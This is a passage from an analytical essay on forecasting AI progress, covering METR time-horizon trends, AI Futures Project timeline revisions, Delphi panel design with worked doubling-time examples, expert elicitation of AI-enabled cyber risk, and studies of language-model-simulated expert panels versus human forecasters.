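Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the growth since GPT-4 could come from models passing through this easy range. That can't explain all of the recent speed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the range, and the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between that model and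 Opus 4.5.

The more serious gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used a general index of AI performance to estimate that the best 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon that OpenAI's data showed for its own research work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The conversion from the index is indirect, and companies' records may include tasks that nobody could have completed, but such errors would have to be enormous to explain the gap. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to self-driving and computer use, and METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields at very different levels. A panel can reasonably use METR's series to forecast its next values, but it needs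 separate evidence to forecast when AI will be able to do a particular job.

### Adjusting the trend by hand

Individual forecasters already adjust METR's trend, and they have erred in both directions. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within two months, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. If the horizon is well above 24 hours at the end of the year, the adjustment will have been too small but still more accurate than the trend alone.

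A year earlier, a large upward adjustment would have been wrong. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that much larger training runs could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The training runs did get larger, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of less than four hours.

The AI Futures Project has published a longer record of both its models' forecasts and its members' own overall forecasts. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives two members' median dates, which assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

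| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the first change. They had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its tasks and measured new models, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 had also helped to shorten the estimated doubling time, so he may have counted the same model twice.

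In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and that people disagree strongly about whether time horizons will double faster over time. By August, they preferred a baseline that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

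Kokotajlo had to adjust every input. For current uplift, the evidence ran from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and Kokotajlo chose 2. The staff surveys implied a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 3.5 because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to 5, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The uplift needed for an automated coder was 32 in the full model, but Kokotajlo used 20. The wait is then

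5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast, which also drew on time horizons and company revenue, was six months earlier. Stopping at a doubling time of 3.5 months would have moved the simple result by the same six months, so one subjective choice about an input mattered as much as the whole difference between the simple model and the final judgment.

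All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged Lifland and colleagues. But the same people had chosen the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The three authors also disagreed while using the same model, with 90% dates in 2030, 2050 and 2070.

### How the project's forecasts have fared

The project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Even a single measure, the time horizon, is hard to score. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

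AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revision released that December, moved the forecast date for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the new model assumed less speedup from AI before that point. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The project responded in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. Even the fastest version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

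They then forecast a later milestone, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027. Overall, they judged that the milestone would probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest reason for the change, so the report's wide range makes their new dates uncertain too.

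Members of the AI Futures Project have some record of short-run accuracy. The project reports that three of its staff who shared their names in the AI Digest survey for 2025 ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did worst on questions where they had expected faster progress than occurred. A Delphi panel could include such people without relying on them alone, and would require them to respond to forecasters who start from different assumptions.

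### A worked example

Suppose a panel in May 2026 wants to forecast the best 80% horizon a year later, starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T* the number of days ahead and *D* the doubling time in days, the forecast is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*T*/*D*)

The organizer takes METR's doubling time of 131 days as the baseline. That figure is for the 50% horizon, but METR finds a very similar trend for the 80% horizon. Three invented experts then propose their own doubling times.

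| Forecaster | Doubling time | Reason | Forecast for May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 days | Trend since 2023 | 21 hours |
| Expert A | 90 days | AI is now speeding up AI research | 52 hours |
| Expert B | 120 days | Recent growth was faster, but partly a one-time gain | 26 hours |
| Expert C | 180 days | Companies can't keep expanding training so quickly | 13 hours |

The panel's median is 26 hours, and its answers range from 13 to 52. The experts' doubling times differ by a factor of two, but after a year the horizons they predict differ by a factor of four.

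Smaller differences in doubling time also compound. If Expert B shortens the doubling time by ten days, to 110, the forecast rises from 26 hours to 31, or by 21%. The same change raises a two-year forecast by 47% and a three-year forecast by 78%. METR's change of tasks had a larger effect. With the old doubling time of 165 days, the baseline for May 2027 would be 14 hours instead of 21.

The median has a practical advantage over the mean because it gives 26 hours whether the panel reports horizons or doubling times. Averaging the three experts' horizons gives 30 hours, while averaging their doubling times gives 130 days, which corresponds to 22 hours.

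Asking the experts for a date makes their disagreement easier to plan around. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revisit their assumptions once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If that means an 80% horizon of 80 working hours, the horizon must double 4.7 times from 3.1 hours. Expert A expects this by July 2027, Expert B by November 2027 and Expert C by August 2028. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so the experts' dates don't diverge the way their horizon forecasts do.

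### Tying judgment to measurements

A benchmark forecast is useful mainly if people know what the result would imply. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey asking 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters for the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

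The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then supposed that evaluations had found AI better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. On that assumption, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, closing about four-fifths of the gap. Neither group thought that AI beating humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027.

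The groups still disagreed about what rapid progress would do to society. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling in a year, the experts' median forecast was over 18% and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Measurements of AI could therefore settle the dispute about how fast it is progressing but do little to resolve the one about its effects. The sample was tiny, and people may not revise their forecasts in practice the way they say they would.

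Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, come closer to combining the two methods. They asked how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy working malware after tricking its way into a large company's systems. Professional forecasters had provided a baseline of 25% without AI. Experts in AI and cybersecurity then adjusted this baseline for a series of hypothetical AI models, each able to solve a harder task from the Cybench benchmark than the last. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest of the five tasks and five and a half hours for the hardest.

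The researchers followed the IDEA protocol. For each task, experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down an estimate with a reason, five minutes to see and discuss one another's estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise their own. The final estimates implied that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

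These numbers are fragile. Of 20 people invited, 7 answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misread the question. The rest still disagreed widely. The 25% baseline was also a judgment, so an error in it would affect every later estimate. The general method is still promising, because the experts said in advance what each result would mean. By the end of 2025, the best score on Cybench had reached 82%, and anyone could look up what the panel had thought that would imply.

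The approach becomes laborious for a full risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models with tens of parameters, each estimated at five capability levels. With 20 parameters, an expert would make 100 estimates in each round. The researchers therefore let experts complete the two rounds in their own time over a longer period.

### A combined protocol

A panel on the time horizon could proceed as follows.

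1. The organizer fixes the question, including the success rate, the deadline, the version of METR's tasks, and what happens if METR retires them.
2. The organizer publishes the baseline with its data and code, having chosen the starting year of the trend before anyone forecasts.
3. Each panelist privately gives a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile, with a written reason for any departure from the baseline.
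4. The facilitator sends everyone the group's median and all the reasons, and points out where several adjustments depend on the same fact.
5. Panelists privately revise their forecasts or keep them, and the facilitator takes the median.
6. After the deadline, the organizer scores the baseline, the first-round median and the last-round median separately.

Panelists should answer in hours, since people in Goodwin's experiment did less well when asked for the size of an adjustment. They should also see the doubling time that their answer implies. Panelists make their first estimates after seeing the baseline but not one another's answers. Hiding the baseline would reduce anchoring among people who don't follow METR's work, but many experts already know the trend. The organizer could hide the baseline from a random half of the panel in the first round and compare the two groups' estimates.

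For a quantity that grows exponentially, a sensible error is the number of doublings between forecast and outcome:

error = |log₂(forecast / outcome)|

Suppose the panel in the worked example raises its median from 26 hours to 30 in the second round, and the outcome is 40. The error is 0.90 doublings for the baseline, about 0.63 for the first round and 0.42 for the second. The panel's initial adjustment therefore reduced the error by 0.27 doublings, and the second round reduced it by another 0.21. Scoring only the final forecast would not separate these two gains. Some panelists should also revise their forecasts without seeing any reasons, to test whether the reasons helped or only the chance to think again.

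The organizer can also score a forecast halfway between the baseline and the last-round median on a logarithmic scale, here about 25 hours. This forecast is easy to calculate, and company forecasters have often adjusted too much. It would do worse than the panel in this example, but one result is too little to judge either forecast by. A better test would cover a dozen measures every quarter, including company revenue and other outcomes that don't all depend on the same models.

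### Saturated tests and new models

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A saturated test stops distinguishing between strong models, and the intervals around horizon estimates widen long before every score reaches 100%. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval was already 12 times the lower end. The 80% horizon is shorter, so using it delays this problem. The organizer can also ask for the probability that the horizon will exceed the highest value the test can reliably measure, because that forecast can be scored even when a forecast of the exact horizon can't.

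Replacing the tasks continues the series but can change the trend, as METR's revision did. METR also can't test every model, and its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a published horizon. A panel could forecast AI progress well and still lose points because nobody had measured the best model. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and tests that stay secret, which would give the panel more than one series to work from.

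New models may also appear between rounds. RAND's 1964 panels waited about two months between questionnaires. If the horizon doubles every 120 days, it is expected to grow by about 41% in that time, so a second-round forecast could improve just because it was made later. Publication delays add to the problem. METR (2026) published its September 23 observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and by then it had already released a fuller assessment based on much more internal information. Rounds of a week or less would help. If an important result still arrives between rounds, the organizer should recalculate the baseline by the same rule, so that the panel gets no credit for news that would have changed the trend anyway.

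### Private knowledge and overcorrection

People inside AI companies may know about models that outsiders have never seen. They can use that knowledge in a forecast but often can't explain it, and feedback works best when panelists give reasons. METR faced the same problem as an outside assessor. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

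Excluding insiders would deprive the panel of some of its best-informed forecasters, but if they took part, other panelists might follow an unexplained high forecast from them or dismiss it as salesmanship. The facilitator could report and score insiders' medians separately. An outside group with access, such as METR, could also give the whole panel a short statement of its conclusions and uncertainty. Panelists would still have to trust the source, but they would all be reacting to the same information.

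Forecasters have underestimated AI since 2022, but the recent trend already includes the fast progress they missed. Raising every forecast by a fixed factor could therefore count that progress twice. Suppose the panel chooses a 120-day doubling time because growth has sped up, then multiplies its 26-hour forecast by 1.5 because past panels were too low. The resulting 38 hours implies a doubling time of about 101 days, although no panelist gave a reason for that number.

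A correction should be based on the panel's own scored forecasts of the same series, measured against the same kind of baseline. If those forecasts have been too low by an average of half a doubling over many quarters, it is reasonable to raise the next one somewhat. LEAP's misses on other questions are weaker evidence for a correction. The eight-hour horizon did not arrive in August 2025, which is a reason to keep the correction small at first.

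## Can language models replace a human panel?

Language models can already do much of the routine work of a Delphi study, and the best forecasting systems built on them are about as accurate as skilled people on short-range questions. A panel of simulated experts is a weaker substitute for a human panel, because five copies of a model differ much less than five people. Researchers are still trying such panels because human experts are scarce and slow. A panel forecasting METR's time horizon would need rounds of a week or less, and a simulated one can finish a two-round study in about ten minutes.

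### Assistants, extra panelists and whole panels

The most modest use of a model is to help the facilitator. In the 272-expert study of AI risks, a model summarized the panelists' comments between rounds. The panelists still made all the judgments, and a person could check the summary against the comments.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an extra panelist. They first gave it 40 propositions from six published expert consensus statements, on topics such as concussion and back pain, and told it to use only earlier evidence. Gemini fully matched the experts on 38 of the 40, although the paper's discussion section says 84% of 32. Gemini may also have seen the published conclusions during training, and telling it to ignore them is a weak safeguard. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that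 a model told to "forget" later events does not behave as if it had never known them.

Six sleep specialists and Gemini then rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini agreed with the specialists' majority on 19. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping drugs. Gemini endorsed them because they work in the short term, while the specialists were wary of the limited long-term data. The specialists also gave reasons based on practical experience, which Gemini never did.

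In the last part of the study, Gemini and small panels of senior experts answered long questionnaires about exercise. Gemini's answers disagreed with the experts' on only 4 of 159 strength-training topics. But 82% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so a panelist who agreed with everything would also have matched them most of the time. The study did not test feedback, because everyone answered only once. It also measured agreement on advice rather than forecasting accuracy.

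Other researchers have replaced the whole panel. Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for every role, including the facilitator's. They gave each simulated expert a random nationality, education and specialty, and ran five rounds on the future of generative AI. The rounds produced themes, such as geopolitical tension and regulation, which can't be scored for accuracy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, all running on the same small model.

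### How Scalable Delphi works

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels much more thoroughly. Their standard panel is five copies of one model, usually GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1. Each copy receives a persona, a short description of the expert it should play. For cybersecurity questions, the personas are a network defense specialist, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer.

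In the first round, each simulated panelist receives the question and the evidence, then gives a best estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarizes the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement, without attributing views to panelists or recommending a number. The panelists then confirm or revise their estimates, and a program takes the mean or median.

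This follows Rowe and Wright's advice to show reasons along with averages. The results are hard to check because Lorenz and Fritz want to estimate quantities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that a certain kind of attack would succeed. They therefore tested the panels on similar quantities with known answers and compared them with human panels.

### Guessing a missing score

For the first test, they took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing the average of the visible scores would have missed by 12 to 20 points. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98.

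Memory doesn't seem to explain the result. Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall scores on Cybench, the one benchmark that partly predates their training cutoffs, without showing them the other scores. The models' answers were off by 13 to 19 points. But the result did depend on identifying the agents. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the correlations within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30.

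The test is easier than forecasting, though. One simulated panelist put GPT-4o at about 30% because it seemed weaker than a model that had scored 38% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. On one benchmark, the errors were largest when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel could see. Forecasts of AI progress always have this problem because they concern models better than any that exist. The panelists also answered only once, so the high correlations are evidence of the language models' knowledge, but not that feedback rounds help.

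### Simulated and human panels on the same questions

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with two rounds each. One was the malware study, in which experts had adjusted a 25% baseline for AI models of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points. However, a second human panel had differed from the first by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the second, and nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

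The second study gives a more detailed comparison. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how AI might increase the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, and superforecasters led a discussion between the rounds. The researchers also put the questions to five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas answered only once, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

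The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its inputs. Halving each of the estimates for the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack reduces the expected harm to an eighth. For some levels of AI ability, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

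Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to their own panels. The table gives final medians for the most capable AI in the study, along with the starting values for attacks without AI.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5's quantities had tended to be lower than the human experts', while those from Opus 4.1, made by the same company, were much higher. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated panels with a single rule such as "raise the quantities".

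The human experts are not a perfect standard either. One apparently ignored the baseline that AI was supposed to raise and gave an estimate only a third as high. But the simulated panel sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI than for a less capable one, even though its instructions stated that the more capable AI could do everything the other could.

Murray and colleagues used simulated panels alone for the other eight kinds of attack, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In two cases, the estimates implied that current AI would reduce the expected harm. The researchers say this is partly because the model tends to give narrower ranges than the baseline's. They advise against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers.

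### Forecasts that reality can score

Ordinary forecasting questions are a better test of accuracy because they eventually have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually collects new ones. In late 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

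The superforecasters last answered questions for this comparison in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

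Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome divided by the bots'. A 20-point gap means the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower than the professionals', and a 0.26-point gap means about 0.3% lower. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

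Results from open competitions are similar. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one such system, but had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price, so their task amounts to expert adjustment with the price as the baseline. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculates that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten the price. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore mean that both have learned to make only small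 changes to a good baseline.

These results don't show that a simulated Delphi panel can forecast AI progress several years ahead. Most of the questions resolve within months. The leading systems also search for news and combine several models, whereas the panelists in Scalable Delphi rely on their training and the evidence in their instructions. GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024, before the release of o3 and GPT-5, so without a thorough briefing, a panel of GPT-5.1 experts would base its forecasts on very outdated information.

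### Five experts or one model?

The main objection to simulated panels is that copies of one model learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose every panelist's error has variance *s*² and any two panelists' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error of *n* panelists is

*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. The table gives the variance of the average as a share of one panelist's variance.

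| Correlation of errors | 5 panelists | 50 panelists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.9, a panel of 50 is hardly better than a single panelist. The formula also leaves out any constant bias.

On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model gave first-round estimates that differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. On the malware questions, they also replaced the five specialist personas with five identical descriptions of a superforecaster. This moved the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points, compared with the 16.6-point difference between the two human panels.

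The personas therefore add some variety, but the choice of model matters more. These figures measure how much estimates differ, not how correlated their errors are, and panelists who all know the right answer will also agree. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.943 between seven models' probabilities for football match results, but much of that agreement could likewise come from knowing which team was stronger.

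On one of the ransomware questions, most of the language-model panelists made the same mistake. Panelists had to estimate the average ransom, and according to the background sheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. The human experts assumed the question meant victims who paid, and started from $550,000. Four of the five GPT-5.1 panelists and four of the five Opus 4.1 panelists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. Giving the panelists different personas did not prevent the mistake, and neither did using a model from a different company. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten model panelists started near $550,000.

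Feedback then made the Opus panel worse. The mediator reported an average of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. That expert, the only panelist to interpret the question as intended, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Its stated reason began, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others had factored in the chance of payment.

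Bertolotti and Mari had expected such bandwagon effects to be negligible in simulated panels, because no panelist has a stronger personality than the others. The Opus panelist moved toward the majority anyway, much as people do when they see an average. The Opus panelists could not have corrected the others through their written reasons, because they left out the multiplication. Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the models' longer reasoning records, which the mediator never received.

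Feedback also makes the final spread a poor guide to uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the first-round spread and at disagreement between models. A panel using several companies' models would provide both, though different models can still share a mistake, as they did on the ransom question.

Adding more models helps only up to a point. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench questions. In 11 of 16 comparisons, at least one of about 70 pairs beat the strongest single model, though with that many pairs, some may have won by luck. Combining more than two models did not consistently improve the forecasts. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the ten best did, although many of the added bots were probably bad forecasters.

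Peng and colleagues also cite a finding by Aitchison and colleagues that the strongest models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a weaker model whose forecasts differ from theirs may add more to a group than another strong model. Rowe and Wright make the same argument for a varied human panel.

### Experiments that human panels can't afford

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people know both a specialist field and AI well enough to give meaningful estimates. It suggests that simulated experts could replace or supplement human experts in a structured process such as Delphi. Their clearest advantage is cost. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware study with GPT-5.1 for $1.69 in five minutes, and the ransomware study for about $11 in 11 minutes.

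At those prices, a researcher can run the same panel many times. A human Delphi study normally produces one result, so nobody learns how much a second panel's result would have differed. Repeated runs of a simulated panel show how much its answer varies by chance, but they don't reveal a bias that every run shares.

Researchers can also easily rerun a simulated panel when new evidence arrives. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, then added measurements made after 2018. GPT-5.1's median forecasts fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the median dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimeters. That is a large change for a few years of measurements that were close to the earlier trend, and the researchers don't claim that its size was right. Someone still has to check whether the new evidence justifies so large a change.

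Language-model panels may be most valuable for testing Delphi itself one feature at a time, which few human experiments have done. A researcher could run panels on 200 resolved questions under four conditions, in which the panelists answer again after seeing no feedback, only averages, only reasons, or both. At the malware study's rate of about 34 cents per question, running every condition ten times would cost around $2,700. The experiment could show whether reasons help more than averages, and on which kinds of question.

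The questions would have to resolve after the models' training data ends, and the panelists would have to work without current search results. Otherwise a model might reproduce the answer from its training data or look it up, and instructing it to disregard the answer would not solve the problem. A useful check, which Lorenz and Fritz ran on Cybench, is to ask the model for the answer without giving it the evidence and see whether it answers correctly anyway.

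The results might not apply to people. Simulated panelists don't get tired, drop out or worry about their reputations. The two models also responded differently to the same kind of feedback on the ransom question. An effect that appeared across several companies' models would still be worth testing on a human panel.

Simulated panels could also improve human studies by testing the questionnaire. They exposed the ambiguity in the ransom question. Even if its forecasts were worthless, a simulated panel might also have revealed the problem with Gordon and Helmer's item on personality-changing drugs before any expert saw it.
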